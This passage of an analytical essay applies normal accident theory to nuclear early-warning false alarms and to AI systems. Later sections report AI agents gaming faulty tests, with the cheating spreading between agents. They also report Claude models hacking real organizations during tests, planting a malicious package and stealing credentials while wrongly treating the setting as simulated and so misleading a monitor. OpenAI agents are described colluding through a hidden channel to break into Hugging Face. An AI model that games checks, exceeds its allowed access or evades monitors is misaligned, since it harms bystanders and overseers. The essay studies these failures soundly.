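The Thule case concerns redundancy. On the night of November 24, 1961, according to a list of mishaps from the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, Strategic Air Command headquarters lost all contact with NORAD and with its three main warning radars, one of them at Thule. The supposedly separate lines all ran through one relay station in Colorado, where a motor had overheated. The Air Force kept a B-52 circling near Thule as a backup to the communication lines, and its crew radioed that the radar was still there. In January 1968, a bomber on this watch caught fire and crashed on the sea ice near the base with four hydrogen bombs aboard. There was no nuclear explosion. Sagan worried that a crash and detonation at the base itself would have destroyed the radar and the backup together, just as a Soviet first strike would. The bomber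 watch, which had settled the 1961 false alarm, could therefore have caused a much worse one.

Sagan concluded that common sense, outsiders' restraint and luck had prevented disaster at least as often as the organization had. He argued that those who think nuclear weapons can be managed safely forever should therefore have to prove it, without appealing to "a perfect safety record that never really existed." In a review quoted by Princeton University Press, Perrow wrote that Sagan had brought accident theory "much closer to maturity."

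A high-reliability theorist can answer that all of these alarms were caught, which is what good organizations are supposed to do. But a near miss is evidence about both the safeguards that failed and the one that held, and the incidents are too few to settle much. *A Limit to Safety* (Borrie 2014), a paper for the UN's disarmament research institute, reproduces a list of 13 incidents of near nuclear use between 1962 and 2002. If all 13 were alike and independent, which is a generous assumption, and each had carried a 21 percent chance of nuclear use, the world would still have come through all of them about one time in 20 (0.79^13 ≈ 0.05). So the record makes very high risks implausible, but it is consistent with a chance per incident of either one in ten or one in a million. A better estimate requires examining what would have happened next in each incident.

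### How close the Soviet incidents came

*Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) covers the Soviet side of the Cold War. The best-known case occurred on the night of September 26, 1983, when a new Soviet satellite system reported several missiles launched from the United States. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false, and the usual story is that he prevented a nuclear war.

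Podvig thinks a catastrophe was "extremely unlikely" even without Petrov. The alarm had already gone up automatically through the command chain to the General Staff, where such alarms arrived fairly regularly, and there is no evidence that anyone there considered acting on it. If they had, they could have obtained at most a "preliminary command" from the country's leaders. In peacetime, Soviet forces could not physically carry out a launch order. The preliminary command connected the channels that could transmit one, and commanders then waited for confirmation, normally nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.

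He is also skeptical about the January 1995 incident, in which a Norwegian research rocket triggered a Russian alarm and President Boris Yeltsin said he had used his nuclear briefcase. No disinterested source confirmed Yeltsin's claim, and some evidence suggests that officials demonstrated the briefcase to him a day later.

The less famous incidents may be more informative. In January 1978 a radar commander, showing off his equipment to a visiting party official, ran it in training mode without telling his superiors. A warning of the simulated Chinese attack reached the General Staff and was canceled about seven minutes before the supposed impact. NORAD made nearly the same mistake with its tape 22 months later. In the mid-1970s a malfunction sent about thirty missile command centers an order to go on combat alert. All but one recognized the order as an error and ignored it.

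Blair (2014) contradicts this picture of Soviet caution. He writes that the Soviets copied the American policy of launch on warning, which means firing on the evidence of satellites and radar before any warhead has landed. Podvig says they considered this policy but chose to rely on retaliating after an attack, because their radars stood on Soviet territory and would have detected missiles too late, and because they expected enough of their own missiles to survive. Podvig's account is more convincing because it explains how the procedure worked at each step, but it rests largely on memoirs and interviews, and he concedes that there are almost no documents on the accidents.

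If he is right, the Soviet case poses a problem for both sides of the argument about Perrow. The Soviet warning system was unreliable, and its operators knew it. Safety came more from a built-in delay between warning and launch than from the excellence of the organization, and under Perrow's theory such slack should help. But Borrie argues that nuclear control systems must be tightly coupled for deterrence to work, and the Soviet Union apparently deterred the United States for decades without tight coupling, so how tightly a state couples warning to launch is partly a choice.

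States can also adopt more dangerous policies. Russia's published doctrine has mentioned launch on warning since 2020, and a 2024 revision extended the wording to massive attacks by aircraft and other weapons. Podvig doubts that the underlying procedures have changed but says that a real move to launch on warning would make false alarms more dangerous. He still thinks nuclear command appears to be the kind of system that has normal accidents.

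### What AI would add

Borrie and Podvig use Perrow without discussing AI. Paul Scharre connected the two subjects in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), which applies normal accident theory to weapons that select their own targets. Many other warnings about AI in nuclear command make a similar argument without using the theory, and parts of that argument are older than today's AI. In 1987 Borning was concerned about "data fusion," software that merges reports from many sensors into one picture because people can no longer do it by hand in time. He noted that such programs, including the AI of his day, usually give no sign when a situation is beyond what they can handle. In October 1960, NORAD's system reported a massive Soviet attack with 99.9 percent certainty because the radar at Thule had detected the rising moon.

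AI would make nuclear command more complex. In 1980, officers could compare NORAD's sensor data with the screens in Nebraska. If one model combines the satellite, radar and intelligence data into a single conclusion, sources that look separate all depend on that model, and a flaw in it affects everything the officers see. This kind of flaw, called a common-mode failure, would also be harder to find. Technicians could trace the 1980 alarm to a chip, but a neural network's mistake may be spread over billions of numbers that nobody can translate into a readable rule. The model would also have little data to train on, since no country has ever attacked another with nuclear missiles.

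AI could tighten coupling by speeding up each side's reactions. If one side's software recommends an alert within seconds, and the other side's software treats that alert as a sign of attack, both sides can raise their readiness before officers have finished their first phone call. Scharre compares the danger to stock-market "flash crashes," in which trading programs react to one another. Exchanges can halt trading and cancel the worst trades, but two hostile militaries have no common authority that could stop or reverse an escalation.

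Critics sometimes understate the case for AI. Soviet investigators reportedly blamed the 1983 false alarm on software that misread a signal in difficult lighting, and better pattern recognition might have prevented it. A long-range missile takes half an hour to arrive, and faster analysis could leave leaders more of that time to decide. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, argued in 2024 that AI would improve decision-making so long as it never made the decision. In Perrow's terms, the extra time would loosen the coupling, but only if commanders used it to check the warning rather than planning to respond sooner.

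A more accurate warning system can increase the risk of accidental war, because officers may be more likely to believe its false alarms. Podvig says the unreliability of Soviet warning equipment helped keep the country safe, because officers expected it to be wrong. In an invented example, a crude system gives 100 false alarms a year, and officers mistake one in 10,000 of them for a real attack, or one a century. A good AI system cuts the false alarms to one a year. If officers now trust it enough to believe one false alarm in 50, they make the mistake every 50 years, twice as often as before. If they believe only one in 1,000, the new system is ten times safer than the old one. Whether the new system is safer therefore depends on how much officers' trust changes, which a test of the software alone will not measure.

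In the Nautilus Institute's *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Leveson attributes the absence of losses from false alarms mostly to very conservative engineering. She fears that designers will be unable to resist newer and less trustworthy techniques. Sagan would attribute more of the record to luck, but her case for caution about those techniques holds under either explanation.

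### What a human decision can prevent

Governments have mostly responded by promising to keep people in charge. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The next month the US Congress passed a defense law stating that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires positive human action. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, though the United States and Russia voted against it.

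A rule like the one Biden and Xi endorsed does prevent software from launching nuclear weapons by itself. Soviet documents show that officials in the 1980s discussed a mode that would have allowed this, in which a backup command post would fire automatically once it had detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the leadership. Podvig finds that the idea lacked support and that the system never operated that way.

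The rule does much less to prevent a person from making a decision based on false information. Chatham House's *Uncertainty and complexity in nuclear decision-making* (2022) stresses the psychology of the 1983 and 1995 alarms, but Petrov relied on more than good instincts. He could check the satellite's picture as well as the computer's warning, and the picture showed no missiles. He also thought that a real attack would involve far more missiles than the computer had reported. An officer who sees only a model's output and has two minutes to respond is legally in control but has almost no means of exercising that control.

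The United States, Britain and France went further in 2022, when they promised human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" nuclear decisions. The word "informing" covers warning and analysis, where AI is most likely to be used. But human involvement is hard to define once a program has sorted the data, and outsiders cannot check for it. A more useful commitment might specify that officers always see at least one source of evidence that the same software has not processed.

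### Buying software and estimating risk

The two main theories of accidents concentrate on systems already in use. In *Machine Failing* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding traces military software accidents back to how armed forces buy and develop the software. One of his examples is the destroyer *John S. McCain*, which collided with a tanker near Singapore in 2017 after its crew became confused about which console was steering the ship. Ten sailors died. Better training might have helped, but it might also have helped if developers had watched sailors use the touchscreens before the design was final. NORAD's filler messages were a similar problem, since someone had chosen that format years before the chip failed.

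Ding's account is more hopeful than Perrow's, because a navy can change how it writes contracts. It applies less well to nuclear command. Users can try out a warning screen in exercises, but nobody can rehearse the conditions that matter most. Borning pointed out that, as far as the public knew, the American and Soviet systems had never been on high alert at the same time.

Alice Saltini and Yanliang Pan, in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2024), propose that nuclear states use probabilistic risk assessment, as regulators of civilian reactors do, to keep the chance of an accidental launch below an agreed limit, whether or not they use AI. Soviet designers set a loosely similar goal, that an unauthorized launch should be about as likely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. Borrie adds that even rough estimates are useful, since few people would board a plane with a one in 10,000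 chance of crashing, even if that figure were imprecise.

Analysts can estimate the yearly risk of a launch caused by a false alarm by multiplying the yearly rate of serious false alarms by the chance that the checks fail and the chance that leaders then order a launch. Militaries can count false alarms, but the other two figures are close to guesswork. If each could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the answer could be wrong by a factor of 100, so no one could use this method to show that a system met a limit of one in a million. Comparing two designs is easier because a figure that is the same for both cancels out. An analyst could estimate whether a new model makes false alarms rarer without knowing what a president would do about one. The comparison fails if the model also makes the president more inclined to believe the alarm.

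## Applying the theory to AI systems in general

In 2018 two researchers separately applied Perrow's argument to AI in general and drew opposite lessons. Maas (2018), in *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'*, argued that even narrow AI, which does one kind of task, may be more prone to normal accidents than nuclear power or aviation. Nobody can fully trace how a neural network arrives at an output, and many AI systems act too fast for a person to step in. Developers and operators also have goals other than safety. A team with a deadline may not report a small anomaly, and a company may keep an incident quiet because the details would help its rivals. Competition makes these problems worse, especially in war, where each side gains by reacting first.

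Maas extended Perrow's warning about safeguards to monitoring software and automatic shutoffs. But he thought some uses of AI were less at risk. A biased sentencing algorithm is a serious problem, yet courts act slowly enough for someone to find the error. In healthcare and transport, everyone involved wants the system to be safe, which makes it easier to share lessons.

He advised changing how people use AI instead of relying on a human supervisor, though he called this advice largely speculative. Regulators could limit a system's speed or independence outside its intended setting, encourage companies to share incident reports, and promote a variety of designs so that one flaw does not make every system fail at once. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) later drew similar recommendations from his paper, including limits on how far society builds AI into important functions.

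In *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, Dietterich (2018) sided with the Berkeley researchers. He argued that because every AI system belongs to a human organization, the people and software doing risky work should operate together as a high-reliability organization. The software would monitor its own behavior and the team's for near misses, and it would combine several different models so that no single model's error decides the outcome. It could also halt operations if it detected overconfidence or complacency in the staff. Perrow might have objected that such a monitor adds another part that affects all the others.

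Dietterich also thought that nobody should deploy AI where the surrounding organization cannot become highly reliable. South Wales Police used face recognition at 15 public events. It picked out 234 people with outstanding warrants and raised 2,451 false alarms, so about 91 percent of its alerts were wrong. A police force can cope with that error rate if staff check each alert before anyone acts. Dietterich opposed putting the same software in body cameras because an officer facing an armed suspect cannot make that check. Maas made a similar argument about the courts, and both thought the danger depended partly on how much time people have between the software's output and the action.

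Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, cite both schools and consider groups of AI systems. A shutdown procedure that is safe for one system may be dangerous if every system follows it at once, just as a hospital can manage without one sick doctor but not without all its doctors. A partial shutdown can also be dangerous, as it would be if air traffic controllers went on strike while pilots kept taking off. They leave these as open problems. They see benefits in companies and governments overseeing AI together, but warn that cooperation could make institutions depend on one another and link their work in unexpected ways.

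Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, tried to reconcile the two schools by considering how organizations change over time. They draw on earlier researchers' idea that an organization may be highly reliable at first, but its staff gradually drift from the written procedures toward quicker habits. These habits work until an emergency demands close coordination that the staff are no longer prepared for, and then a normal accident can follow.

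They also proposed rating an AI system before it fails. The analyst records how long an output takes to have an effect, how often a person checks it, how visible the system's state is and how easily someone could correct an error. The analyst also scores coupling and complexity, and estimates the worst case by imagining that an enemy has taken control of the AI. The scores depend on judgment, as Perrow's chart did, but analysts can at least compare them to see where they disagree.

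### Complexity and coupling in AI systems

AI has several of Perrow's marks of complexity. Operators have to infer a model's state from its outputs, and even its developers only partly understand how it works. But Perrow was mainly concerned with how parts affect one another, which is not quite the same as opacity. A model that nobody understands can still play a simple role in a larger system, for example if it reads X-rays and sends each result to one doctor.

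AI agents, models that carry out multi-step tasks by taking actions in software or in the world, fit the theory better because many of them may share files, tools and messages. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that a group of agents can be unsafe even if each agent is safe alone, and that updating one agent's software can change how the whole group behaves. Safety tests on single agents therefore cannot predict cascading errors or collusion, according to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026). One anonymous expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, feared that people would lose track of millions of agents and get behavior "we never foresaw or intended."

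Coupling depends more on the deployment than on the model. When a lawyer reads a model's draft contract before anyone signs it, the system has a delay and a person who can catch mistakes. Both are missing when one agent acts directly on another's output. Human review can also stop being much of a buffer as the volume grows. A reviewer who approves 20 software changes in an eight-hour day has 24 minutes for each, but only 48 seconds at 600 changes a day.

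*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) lists "strong coupling" among the dangers, but uses the term for agents that are too close and too similar, so that bad patterns spread quickly among them. Part of this is what Perrow would call common-mode failure, since copies of one model share its blind spots even if they never exchange messages.

### How cheating spreads between agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) measured how readily one agent's misconduct affects others. Vaid gave agents programming problems with one faulty test, which every correct program failed. Vaid told them not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by writing a program that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

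In the largest experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, all running the same OpenAI model. Each agent saw the code that six neighbors had submitted in the previous round. In each network, Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that always submitted honest code. Among the rest, the share that cheated rose from 11 percent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbor cheated 44 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for the others.

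Some of that gap may exist because cheating was easier on some problems, which would produce both more cheats and more cheating neighbors. Smaller experiments, in which Vaid controlled what each agent saw, are better evidence of causation. With the same model, cheating rose from 44 to 96 percent when the team's shared record contained one accepted cheat instead of none.

Cheating spread even though an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats. The reviewer withheld its approval but left the code where other agents could read it, and about a third of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated themselves. Removing rejected work from the record altogether might loosen the coupling, and Vaid suggests testing this. Warnings from honest agents helped more than rejection, holding cheating in the large networks to 12 percent after three rounds, compared with 30 percent without them.

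These results do not show that all groups of agents are tightly coupled. When the networks moved on to a second problem, no agent cheated. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's experiments, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Perrow's idea of coupling leaves out this difference between models, because an agent, unlike a pipe, can refuse to pass on what it receives. The ranking of models may not hold elsewhere, since Vaid cites another experiment in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

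The spread of cheating was not a system accident either, since one bad example led to more of the same. Another of Vaid's results is closer to what Perrow described. When Vaid told agents working alone that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 in a group that wasn't told this. The statement was true and looked harmless, and the faulty test alone had led to little cheating, but the two together led to much more.

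### Models that entered real systems

In 2026 Anthropic discovered that Claude models had broken into real organizations' computers during tests of their hacking ability. Its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) described three incidents, and *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) added a fourth and revised the explanation. Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that built the tests.

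Much of what followed looks like one of Perrow's cases. The instructions were inaccurate because the connection was open, and the open connection might have done little harm if the instructions had mentioned it. The instructions also didn't say which machines were off limits. In one test, the fictional company shared its name with a real website, so when Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the fictional target, it attacked the real company. The models ran without the usual safeguards against hacking because Anthropic wanted to measure their full ability.

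In another test, a document for the staff of an invented company included instructions to install a software package that did not exist. Claude Mythos 5 wrote a malicious package with that name and uploaded it to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software comes. The package was online for less than an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company whose scanner installs new packages to check them for malware. The model took login details from the scanner and used them to reach the company's database, so a safety device became part of the accident, as at the Fermi reactor.

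Tight coupling is harder to find in these incidents. The runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, so somebody watching could have stopped them. Anthropic acknowledges that checking the connection beforehand or monitoring the logs live would have helped. The earliest incident happened in January, and nobody identified it until August. The company has since built monitors that halt a run when a model unexpectedly reaches the internet, and it reports that they reliably catch this behavior. A critic of Perrow such as Hopkins could reasonably call the incidents failures of management.

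The models' behavior fits the theory least. In July Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of alignment, the match between what a model does and what its developers intend. The company took Claude's written reasoning at face value and concluded that the model had believed it was in a simulation. By September Anthropic thought Claude had shown "biased reasoning" and "recklessness."

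Mythos 5 wrote early on that uploading the package would be a real attack if the internet was real. It then took the date on the systems, 2026, as proof that the setting was staged. When Anthropic reran the model from various points in the incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, its behavior hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but attacked it, assuming the company was part of the exercise. An internal research model stopped once it realized its target was real, but in most reruns it continued.

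The operators at Three Mile Island also explained away evidence when they blamed the hot drain pipe on an old leak. But they were trying to protect the reactor, and a gauge showing the water level would probably have changed what they did. Mythos 5 also misunderstood its situation, or at least wrote as if it did, but correcting the misunderstanding made little difference to its actions until no doubt was left.

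Anthropic's training choices may have contributed. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5 and released the one that employees found more usable. That version had missed some training meant to teach models to accept failure when a task is impossible, and Anthropic now calls leaving it out a mistake. This supports what Maas wrote about competing goals.

Anthropic also tested whether a monitor that reads transcripts afterward would have caught the attack. The monitor flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half. The monitor was meant to be a backup, but it relied on the reasoning of the model it was checking, so one piece of bad reasoning could cause both to fail.

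A larger incident in July 2026 involved many agents. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to exchange messages and together broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Perrow worried about unplanned connections between parts of a system, but here the agents looked for such a connection and used it on purpose.

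### Parts that have aims

The main objection to applying Perrow's theory to AI is that the parts in his systems, such as valves, do not pursue goals or look for ways around obstacles. An AI system that competently pursues the wrong goal poses a different danger, because it could cause a disaster without any part of it failing. Like the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, such a disaster could fall outside Perrow's definition of a system accident.

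Backups also protect less well against a system with aims than against random faults, because such a system can try many routes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each route out of a test environment has a one in a million chance of being open, because three independent safeguards would all have to fail. A fault that strikes one route at random would get out one time in a million, while an agent that tries 1,000 independent routes would get out about one time in 1,000. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets before it broke into one.

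The remedies differ as well. Slack gives people time to work out what is going wrong, but it also gives an agent time to keep trying. Simpler connections make an agent easier to watch but don't correct its goal. Correcting the goal may take different training. Anthropic scored models for biased reasoning from 1 (best) to 10. The released Mythos 5 averaged about 4.1, and a version given more of the training that the released model had missed averaged about 2.8.

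Leveson's approach handles this objection better than Perrow's because she treats an accident as a failure of control whether or not a part broke. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), whose title refers to a common measure of a model's accuracy, applies her approach to AI. It criticizes methods that confuse making a system safer with making it work better. The difference matters because improving the abilities of an agent with the wrong goal could make it more dangerous.

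Williams and Yampolskiy deal with the problem by assessing such dangers separately from coupling and complexity. In 2021 they noted that researchers did not usually guard against an AI system escaping from its tests, because people did not believe the systems of the time could do it.

Perrow's defenders can reply that both kinds of danger may occur together, as they did in Anthropic's incidents. No outsiders would have been harmed if the test had been sealed, or if the model had been careful enough to stop when it had an open connection. Anthropic had seen milder forms of the same behavior, but it had never tested a model in a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no intended solution within its limits. The company knew about the separate factors but had not anticipated their combination, which is close to Perrow's definition of a system accident.

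This reply works only if it has limits. If a model's bad goal counts as one more failed part, almost any AI disaster is a normal accident, and the label explains very little. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) accepts that an organization can cause a disaster without a misaligned AI, but holds that anyone applying Perrow to a particular deployment has to explain the interactions involved. An agent that escaped by defeating well-understood safeguards one after another would not be a good example of his theory.

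### Where AI falls under Perrow's policy test

Perrow's test weighs a technology's potential for catastrophe against how difficult it would be to do without it. AI is hard to place under this test because people use it in so many ways and because, as Maas points out, it is easier to reconfigure than a nuclear plant. A model that drafts letters for someone to check would be among the technologies to tolerate and improve. Agents that can run commands on bank or hospital networks are better candidates for restriction. The case for abandoning AI is strongest where a failure could kill many people and ordinary software already does the job, as may be true of a dam's controls.

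Perrow gave most weight to harm to bystanders, which counts against testing an AI's dangerous abilities where it might be able to reach the internet. The three organizations that Claude broke into had no part in the tests. When Anthropic published its July report, it had made contact with two of them, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

The most capable models are the hardest to place in Perrow's scheme. If a misaligned one could kill a large part of humanity, it would rank at the top of his scale of catastrophic potential even if its connections were simple, because his test covers accidents of every kind. Developers could answer that giving up such models would mean giving up medical and scientific advances that have no cheap substitute. Measuring complexity and coupling would not settle that disagreement.

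An assessment of a model can also go out of date even if the model doesn't change. If a company connects a chatbot to its payment system, or lets it pass work to other agents, the chatbot moves toward the dangerous corner of Perrow's chart, where systems are complex and tightly coupled. A regulator who approves models only once, before release, would miss this. Approving each deployment would catch more of these changes but take far more work, since one model can have thousands of deployments.
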